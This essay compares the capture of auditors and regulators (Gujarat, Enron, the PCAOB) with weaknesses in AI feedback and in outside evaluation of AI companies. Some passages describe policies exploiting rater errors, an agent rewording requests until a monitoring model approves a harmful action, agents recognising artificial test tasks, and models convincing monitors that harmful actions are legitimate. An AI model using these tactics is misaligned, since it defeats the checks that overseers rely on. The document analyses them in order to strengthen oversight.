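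The complaints don't show that GPT-4o had changed users' standards. Users may have chosen it because they already liked warmth, and some complained for practical reasons, such as workflows that the change had broken. A preference for warmth also isn't necessarily a mistake. The check is meant to serve users, among others, so calling their new preference an error requires some other standard, such as the accuracy of the answers or what users would have wanted beforehand. OpenAI also let users choose the newer models' tone (Fortune, 2026), so those who want a warm model can have one without imposing it on everyone.

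Fortune described GPT-4o's remaining defenders as a small group, but a small group can matter if it supplies much of the feedback. Suppose that 95% of users tire of flattery and give it a bonus of 0.67 points, while 5% become attached to it and give it 4 points. If all users are equally likely to rate the next model, the average bonus is 0.84, lower than at the start. If the attached users are ten times as likely to respond, the average is 1.82, and the flattering model wins even after the developer subtracts a point. A policy has no lobbyists, but its most devoted users may influence the developer in the same way without being asked. To find out whether the model had changed how users rate answers, a developer would need the same people to rate the same pair of answers before and after months of use.

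## Which safeguards carry over to AI feedback

Random assignment helped in Gujarat because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more business. It would not help where the audited party has no business to give. A safeguard is therefore worth copying only where the weakness it corrected also exists. Some of the weaknesses that audit safeguards correct are absent between a model and its raters, but most are present between an AI company and its outside evaluators.

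### A model and its raters

| Safeguard for auditors | What it was meant to prevent | Closest practice in AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies choosing lenient auditors | Raters receive responses at random and don't know which model wrote them |
| Payment from a central fund | Fees that depend on the result | Raters' pay and renewal don't depend on the scores they give |
| Back-checks | Invented or careless readings | Experts review a random sample of judgements |
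| Ban on consulting | Auditors protecting other income or judging their own work | Different model families write, judge and filter responses |
| Rotation | Auditors growing close to a client | New raters and retrained reward models |

Random assignment stopped Gujarat's plants from choosing their auditors, but a policy in ordinary training already can't choose its raters. Hiding which model wrote a response guards against biases such as raters favouring the version they think their employer wants to release. It doesn't stop a policy from exploiting mistakes that raters would make about any model, which happened in Wen and colleagues' study even though the raters didn't know which version they were judging.

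Random assignment helps a developer find lenient raters. Suppose each rater judges 400 random responses and the average rater approves 60%. Chance would typically move a rater's approval rate by about 2.5 percentage points, so one who approves 70% is almost certainly more lenient than average. If raters picked their own work, that rater might have picked better responses. The comparison can't reveal leniency that all the raters share, though.

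Evaluator shopping becomes a problem when an AI agent can ask for approval repeatedly. Suppose a monitoring model wrongly approves a harmful action 5% of the time, and each rewording of the request gets an independent verdict. An agent that can try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one approval. As with credit ratings, the remedy is to keep every verdict on record and require a review before a later approval can cancel an earlier refusal.

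Raters don't need a central fund to protect them from the policy, which has no money to offer them. But the developer's pay rules can encourage leniency by accident, for example if it renews contracts only for raters who agree with the majority. Pay per judgement also rewards rushing. At $1 per response, a rater who spends ten minutes checking each one properly earns $6 an hour, while one who spends two minutes earns $30. Gujarat's plants similarly paid auditors less than a proper audit cost. Paying for the time a proper check takes therefore carries over well. Bonuses for accuracy are less dependable, because they can't help raters notice errors they lack the time or knowledge to find. Errors rose among Wen and colleagues' passage raters despite a bonus.

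Back-checks carry over best, because they depend on a better second measurement, not on who pays whom. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 judgements and experts recheck a random 2,000, spending half an hour on each, or 1,000 hours in total. If the experts find 30% wrong, their estimate of the error rate is accurate to within about two percentage points. The developer could also repeat this every round, with some old responses mixed in, to see whether its raters were getting worse, which would be direct evidence on whether correctors notice drift.

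Checks can also change what a policy learns, especially if they are frequent, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But Gans and Holden (2026) point out that random checks deter an agent only if it can't tell beforehand whether it will be checked. KPMG used a leaked list to find out which audits the inspectors would choose, but an AI agent might recognize a check simply because the test task looks artificial.

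Back-checks also require experts who are better judges than the raters. In Gujarat, engineers could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. But two experts may disagree about whether a research plan is sound, and then a back-check does little to show whether the rater was right.

Experts may also be in short supply. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that invests in detecting harmful practices and a firm that can pay to redesign a practice once it is caught. The regulator then has to detect the new version. The firm may comply from the start, stop once caught, or keep redesigning. AI monitoring can make a firm that would redesign endlessly stop once caught, but only if the regulator invests above a certain level. Below that level, the regulator may do more work without reducing the harm. If the firm can use AI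 to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest even more.

The model is about firms, but a developer could have the same problem if it penalises one exploit after another while training keeps producing variants. Jin and colleagues add that when people must review whatever the AI flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff who can review only 500 of the roughly 10,000 flagged actions, picked at random, would find four or five harmful ones on average. Raising the detection rate to 99% would barely help, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would let the same staff find about 41.

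The case for separating services is weaker. The American ban on auditors consulting for their audit clients was aimed mainly at income, and a reward model has none. The remaining danger is that a model will check work containing its own mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 1% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 10% when they miss the same ones. Using different model families should bring the figure closer to 1%, unless the families share most of their mistakes.

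It is more useful to separate the evaluator that a developer trains against from the one used to judge whether training worked. An evaluator not used in training gives a fairer test because the policy hasn't learned to exploit its weaknesses. This protection weakens if the developer tries dozens of versions and releases whichever one the second evaluator scores highest, as Singh and colleagues' leaderboard study showed.

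Auditor rotation is the safeguard that carries over least well to AI feedback. A new auditor has no friendships with the client's managers, but most raters never had a relationship with the model in the first place. If everyone in the rater pool misses 40% of invented citations, replacements from the same pool will too. New raters help only if exposure to a model has changed the old ones, as it might with people who use a flattering assistant every day. A developer could test this by giving the same responses to new and experienced raters. If the two groups agree, rotation would lose experience without any benefit.

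Retraining the reward model is more promising if the developer adds comparisons of the current policy's responses, as Wolf and colleagues did. A new reward model trained only on the old comparisons would probably repeat many of the old mistakes.

### An AI company and its evaluators

The problems of auditing apply directly to evaluations of AI companies, because these companies have money, jobs and private information, and often choose who evaluates them, what the evaluators see and what they may publish.

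In October 2026, three staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved a method, but kept all their conclusions.

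*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises those conclusions. Anthropic had judged that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what people want from them. METR agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a high risk.

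One of METR's criticisms concerns models that influence their correctors. Anthropic had tested how well its models could conceal things and used the results to judge whether they could evade its internal monitoring. METR objected that the test left out some tactics, such as convincing the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. According to 春夏冬, real incidents later involved such tactics.

The public version of Anthropic's report omitted examples of worrying behaviour by its models and of how the monitoring responded. After seeing them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier. An evaluator who saw only the public version would have given a more favourable verdict. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and test the whole monitoring system by trying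 to get past it.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can have certain kinds of confidential information removed, and it has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR may disclose what access it actually had.

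Control over redactions can matter more than a veto. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on a much deeper investigation, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to tell readers about the redactions, but readers can't check whether each redaction was justified, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

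Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but here again it left out important information, in this case how close the figure was to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

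METR's independence is harder to judge than its findings. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

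For METR, then, the value of keeping the client (V in the auditor's formula) is mostly access rather than fees. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic announced the new terms a month after Gyges wrote this, but they don't remove the friendships or make the arrangement compulsory.

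METR's published verdicts don't look like those of a captured evaluator. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise it. This is good evidence that METR will deliver bad news. But outsiders see only what an evaluator reports, so they can't tell whether METR has softened or dropped other criticisms.

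The Gujarat model's payment arrangement could be copied fairly directly. Anthropic says that a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay evaluators. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, which recreates the auditor's dependence on the client. Working for several companies also reduces an evaluator's dependence on any one of them, but only if the others don't shut out an evaluator that has embarrassed one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

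Random assignment would need a pool of qualified evaluators and someone other than the company to assign them. Back-checks would need a second evaluator with access to the same private evidence. Companies will resist showing trade secrets to more outsiders, which is reasonable for the most sensitive material. The objection is weaker if a second team repeats only a small sample of the first evaluator's tests under the same confidentiality rules.

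### Capture in AI policy

Companies may also influence the officials who write the rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, research and civil society. They didn't approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy was captured at that point, though many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep out competitors.

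Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider (15 of 17 interviews), then advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, and this may have raised the counts. An expert's belief that companies use a channel isn't evidence that using it changed a policy.

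The first step in Carpenter and Moss's test is to ask what the public interest required. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against calling AI policy captured while people are still debating what it should be.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues were much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), and urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations or contentious readings of privacy, copyright and other laws. The articles often included a justification, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

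The count covers only what journalists reported in those articles, so it can't measure how much capture there is, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the instances also wouldn't meet a strict definition of capture, since a company can break a copyright law without influencing the people who wrote or enforce it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better candidate for that definition. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that successive drafts, written with industry participation, weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional. Comparing the drafts with what each company had asked for could test that claim.

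A more recent dispute concerns a draft AI bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that it had also argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a state AI law. Sharing a draft is an attempt to influence policy, but calling it capture raises the same difficulty as with the tobacco law, because nobody knows what Congress would pass without the draft.

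### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want to combine private expertise with public control. In their view, governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while standards written by industry leave political choices to people whom voters can't hold to account. Their proposal, which they first published in 2019, works as follows:

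1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that they can achieve those results.
3. Each AI company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
4. The government audits the regulators and makes rules for competition between them.

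Hadfield and Clark expect competition among regulators to produce better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably be one of those regulators' customers.

Companies could shop for a lenient regulator, just as bond issuers shop for ratings. The government's audits are meant to prevent this, and for common harms they might. If the companies a regulator oversees approve too many fraudulent transactions, the government will soon see it in the figures and can revoke the regulator's licence. Letting companies choose their regulator would then be harmless, because all the regulators would meet the public's standard.

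Rare disasters are much harder to regulate this way. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one have ten clients each. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and each of the lenient regulator's clients has a 3% chance. After five years, there is a 22% chance that the lenient regulator's clients have had no accidents, and a 39% chance that the strict regulator's clients have had at least one. A government that judged by results could easily withdraw the wrong licence, and companies would have good reason to prefer the lenient regulator if it was cheaper or less intrusive.

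Assigning companies to licensed regulators by lottery would stop them from shopping for lenient ones, but it would also remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve regulation. A government could instead let companies choose their regulator where harms are frequent and easy to count, and use the lottery where a single failure could be catastrophic. Where it used the lottery, it would also have to repeat a random sample of each regulator's tests, because waiting for accidents would provide too little information and provide it too late to prevent harm.

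## Reform after scandal

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt. Safeguards for auditors and regulators have often come after a failure they might have prevented. This pattern suggests a hopeful answer to the problem of weakened overseers. Influence over an overseer builds up until a public scandal leads to reform, which makes the overseer independent again. Attention then fades and the influence returns. The overseer would be compromised some of the time but never permanently, and that might be enough for the optimistic argument about AI feedback.

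### Theories of the cycle

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein divided the life of an American regulatory agency into four stages. In the first, anger about an industry builds for years, often two decades or more, before Congress creates an agency. The young agency is zealous but inexperienced. Its supporters drift away because they think the new law has solved the problem, while the industry's lawyers remain involved. In maturity, the agency settles into routine and avoids conflict with the companies it regulates. In old age it mainly protects them, and Bernstein expected this to continue until a scandal or emergency exposed the failure.

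In Bernstein's account, an industry can capture its regulator without bribes. An agency that has lost its public support still needs allies, and the industry is the only group paying attention. But Bernstein drew his stages from a handful of federal commissions and gave no way to predict how long each stage would last, so his theory can fit almost any history after the fact.

John Coffee, a law professor, explained the cycle more precisely in a 2012 article on the Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He called it a "regulatory sine curve" because oversight tightens after a crash and loosens as markets recover. His explanation starts from the same imbalance as Stigler's. Voters who each lose $5 a year to a bad rule have no reason to learn about it. Losing half a pension in a crash gives them a reason, and politicians can then win votes by taking up the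 cause. For a short time the public is as well organised as the industry. But a reform law usually leaves the details to agencies, which may take years to write them, and by then almost no one except the companies is still taking part.

Roberta Romano, another law professor, argued in 2005 that laws passed in a panic are badly chosen. Sarbanes-Oxley passed the Senate 99–0 and the House 423–3, with little debate about whether its rules for companies would work. Romano reviewed existing research on several of these rules, including the ban on consulting and the requirement for independent audit committees, and found that most of it gave little reason to expect them to improve companies' accounts. Advocates had wanted some of the rules for years, and the scandal created the chance to enact them. Romano later proposed that emergency laws expire unless Congress renews them. But Coffee's theory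 implies that the renewal vote would come just when the public had stopped paying attention.

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2014. They found that its direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, but had declined over time. The evidence was unclear on whether the Act had driven companies away from American stock markets. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, although the research couldn't show that the Act was the cause. Coates and Srinivasan judged the evidence on the Act's overall effect on welfare inconclusive.

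That is a good reply to the claim that the Act was a disaster, but a weaker one to Romano's complaint about how Congress chose its contents. Later research has mostly supported her doubts about the consulting ban. Inspection by a public board, which she did not criticise, has the best evidence behind it. So a panic produced both useful and doubtful reforms, and Congress had no good way to tell them apart at the time.

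### The audit regulator from 2002 to 2026

Audit firms can't cut off funding to that public board, the PCAOB. However, the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and standards, and since a 2010 Supreme Court decision the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will. The board is therefore well protected from auditors but poorly protected from a change of government.

Congress loosened some of the reforms early. In 2010 it permanently exempted small listed companies from having an auditor examine their financial controls, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. But the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) kept growing. A departing member said its budget had risen by about 40% between 2022 and 2025 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). In 2024 the board adopted QC 1000, a demanding new standard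 for how audit firms check the quality of their own work.

In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee advanced a measure to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian struck it out (CFO Brew, *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*, 2025). In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In August the board postponed its quality control standard, QC 1000, by a year. The audit firms' association had asked for the delay, and *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Atkins had pushed for it after hearing from audit firms.

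The SEC then replaced every board member except George Botic, who had served as acting chair. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes the changes as part of Atkins's "back to basics" approach. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, which the board inspects.

#### The outside reviewer

In June 2026 the new board proposed to remove several parts of QC 1000 before they took effect. The most disputed part would have required each firm that audits more than 100 listed companies to have at least one independent person examine how it reached its conclusions about its own quality controls. Someone in that role at Andersen might have asked why the firm let a client remove one of its specialists.

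Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the requirement since 2024, and some firms told the board they couldn't find qualified people. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the firms' association, supported dropping it. Jeffrey Mahoney, of the board's Investor Advisory Group, wanted to keep some form of independent challenge. He argued that the board had overestimated the cost by comparing the job with a directorship at a large company, and had ignored a new pressure on auditors from private equity funds buying into accounting firms.

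As Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, Logothetis's main reason for abolishing the reviewer role was that the reviewer would depend on the firm as auditors depend on their clients. The firm would choose, pay and assess the reviewer, and could remove him, so he might prefer keeping the job to challenging the firm. This is a sound objection to the design, but it supports appointing the reviewer independently at least as well as it supports abolishing the role. Logothetis granted that an effective reviewer would need an independent appointment, but thought this would be difficult to arrange for private firms. He left investors and firms free to seek an outside review.

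*PCAOB Proposes Rollbacks to Quality Control Standard Amid Audit Firm Pushback* (Ho, 2026) describes a compromise that Botic suggested, which was to apply the rule only to firms with more than 500 listed clients. It would then bind only five firms, which audit companies with about 98% of the American stock market's value. Botic doubted that firms of that size would struggle with the cost. The board nevertheless removed the whole requirement in September, and Botic voted for the package despite his disappointment.

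Other changes were smaller. When a firm finds a fault in one audit, it will have to look for similar faults in others only if the fault could have left the auditor's conclusion wrong or without enough evidence. Firms can also discard quality-control records after five years instead of seven. The PCAOB (2026) said it made the changes to lower compliance costs and bring the standard closer to others, and maintained that investors would be no less protected. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the standard takes effect on 15 December.

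#### Inspections and money

The board also wants its inspectors to focus more on firms' quality-control systems. A good system affects every audit a firm does, whereas inspectors can review only a few. In 2025 they were reviewing a little over 900 audits a year. In May the board set up a council of outside advisers to help redesign inspections, and their summer meetings also covered technology and the reporting of results (PCAOB, 2026). But a firm can have an impressive system on paper and still do poor audits, so the shift would be risky if it replaced the inspection of individual audits. It also makes the loss of the outside reviewer more important, because inspectors will be focusing more on a system that only the firm itself regularly evaluates.

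In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Investors still had another route to the board, since the Investor Advisory Group was due to meet in October.

| Year | Budget | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $384.7m | – |
| 2025 | $399.7m | +3.9% |
| 2026 | $362.1m | −9.4% |
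| 2027 | $350m | −3.3% |

The PCAOB's 2027 budget of $350m (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*) is 12% below its 2025 budget and still needs the SEC's approval. The cuts are smaller relative to actual spending, because the board spent about 6% less than its budget in 2025 and had underspent for years. Pay fell much further. The chair's salary for 2026 dropped by 52%, from $672,676 to roughly $323,000, and other members' salaries by 42%. Atkins had been calling these salaries excessive since 2007.

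Botic was satisfied that the board could still do its job with its 2026 budget. Kara Stein, another member at the time, voted for it too, but warned in a statement on the PCAOB website that the board might lose skilled staff and that the results "may not be known for several years." The budget comes to about $5 for every $1 million of American shares.

#### Reading the turn

Enforcement has weakened on some measures. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board disciplined auditors in 37 cases in 2025, down from 51, and that penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. Most of the 2025 cases ended before Williams left. But JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* notes that the penalties were above the average for 2020 to 2024. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases*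 (2026) also records five new specialist enforcement units in November and a proposal to make its inspections of brokers' auditors permanent. Both steps suggest that the board has not simply given in to the industry.

A change of government explains the board's turn away from strict oversight in 2025 better than Coffee's curve, in which strictness declines as memories of a scandal fade. If fading memories of Enron were the cause, the board should have been weakest just before 2025, but its budget was then at its highest and it had just adopted its toughest quality standard. The SEC had also replaced the board's leadership after the elections of 2016 and 2020, and the second change led to stricter oversight.

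Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the case for capture is incomplete. Audit firms wanted the outside reviewer removed, lobbied for it and succeeded. But Atkins already favoured a smaller and cheaper board, so politicians may have wanted the policy even without the lobbying, as with the Minerals Management Service. Botic, who regretted losing the reviewer, thought nobody could measure the costs and benefits well enough to settle the question.

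The episode does support Coffee's point about attention. Audit firms objected to a technical provision for two years, while most investors have probably never heard of it. If the change does damage audits, nobody may know until a large company fails.

### How much misconduct a scandal reveals

Reform prompted by scandals can correct only what comes to light. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much fraud stays hidden. A count of known frauds leaves out the undetected ones, so the researchers needed a group of companies that had suddenly come under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

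When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all of its clients had to find new auditors, including clients with nothing to hide. The new auditors had no past opinions to defend and could blame any errors on Andersen. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies. One study compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light at Andersen's former clients and at companies with other auditors.

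Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 companies and that fraud was equally common in both. Over the next two years, investigators expose 60 frauds among Andersen's former clients and 20 among the others. If the extra scrutiny caught every fraud at the former clients, there were 60 in each group, and ordinary scrutiny caught 20 of the 60, or a third. In general,

frauds exposed at other companies ÷ frauds exposed at former Andersen clients = ordinary detection rate ÷ detection rate under extra scrutiny.

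The ordinary detection rate can't be higher than its ratio to the rate under extra scrutiny, because the rate under extra scrutiny can't exceed 100%. If the new auditors missed some frauds, the ordinary rate is lower than that ratio. For example, if there were 90 frauds in each group, extra scrutiny caught two-thirds of them and ordinary scrutiny caught 22%.

Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one corporate fraud in three comes to light in normal times. They concluded that about 10% of large American public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. Doxey and colleagues' low count of wrong accounts is compatible with this estimate, because their count left out undiscovered errors and because securities fraud covers more than false accounts.

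The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If fraud was 50% more common among them, the 60 frauds would correspond to only 40 in the other group, and ordinary scrutiny would have caught half of those. Tests for such a difference before the collapse showed little sign of one. Investors also examined every company more closely after Enron, so detection at the other companies was probably better than usual, and the true ordinary rate may be lower than a third.

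The additional frauds found at Arthur Andersen's clients after the firm collapsed had already existed before then. They came to light because someone with no stake in the earlier audits re-examined the companies. Without a scandal at one client, most of the hidden frauds at the others might never have been discovered.

### When a scandal would correct AI feedback

For the same cycle to repair the feedback that trains AI systems, a failure would have to meet four conditions:

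1. Somebody whose judgement the system hasn't influenced can see it.
2. Investigators can trace it to the feedback, and not just to the model in general.
3. People survive it in a position to make repairs.
4. The repair takes hold faster than the influence returns.

Enron met the first three conditions. Its creditors wanted cash, which no accounting method could supply, and investigators had Andersen's e-mails. Many investors lost their savings, but Congress could still respond. Reform was slow, but clients' influence over their auditors had also built up slowly.

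OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 meets most of the conditions. Users saw the problem within days, partly because they remembered how the model had behaved the week before. The update had not yet changed the standard they judged it by. OpenAI traced the fault partly to user ratings, though only the company had the data to do so. The failure was survivable for OpenAI and most users, whatever harm it did to a few. The quick rollback left users little time to form new habits. This fourth condition looks less secure over a longer period, because OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back when users missed its usual warmth, a milder form of the behaviour that had caused the scandal.

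A slow change in what raters approve would be much harder to catch. Suppose a developer's raters approve 40% of wrong answers at first and that this share rises by two percentage points every quarter. Each quarter, the developer has experts identify 400 wrong answers and counts how many the raters had approved. Chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about 3.5 points from one quarter to the next, so no single rise would stand out. After ten quarters, the raters would approve 60%. That 20-point increase is nearly as large as the one Wen and colleagues found on their passages, but no single event would have drawn attention to it.

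Comparing the tenth quarter with the first would easily reveal the change, but only if someone thought to do it and the experts had kept their own standards while using the same assistants as everyone else. The cause would also be difficult to trace, because the developer would have changed its models and its instructions to raters over those two and a half years. And there may be no equivalent of Enron's creditors. A program that crashes will eventually expose a lenient rater, but slightly overconfident advice about a career or a marriage may never lead to anything that people connect with the rating.

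Optimists can fairly reply that AI developers fix problems in days, while governments take months or years. A developer can withdraw a model without legislation, and it usually still has the previous one. Fast repair also lets the developer learn from many small failures before a large one occurs. If each cycle of failure and repair is short enough, no single period of bad feedback lasts long.

Repair time is only part of the cycle, though. If influence takes time I to return after a repair, somebody notices the resulting failure after a further time D, and the next repair takes R, the corrector is compromised for this share of the time:

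(D + R) ÷ (I + D + R).

The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | I | D | R | Share of time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 20 years | 5 years | 1 year | 23% |
| AI feedback, obvious failure | 60 days | 30 days | 2 days | 35% |
| Same, with instant repair | 60 days | 30 days | 0 days | 33% |
| Same, but noticed sooner | 60 days | 10 days | 2 days | 17% |
| AI feedback, slow drift | 60 days | 600 days | 2 days | 91% |

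Once repairs take two days, making them faster gains almost nothing, while noticing the failure 20 days sooner halves the time compromised. The developer in the last row acts just as quickly once it notices the failure, but it is unaware of the failure for most of the cycle.

Slow drift would also be harder to repair than the fault OpenAI removed in two days. OpenAI could go back to the previous version because it didn't have the new fault. After a gradual change, the previous version is nearly as bad as the current one. A developer that went back two years would lose two years of real improvements, and the people judging the replacement would still have the standards they had adopted during the drift.
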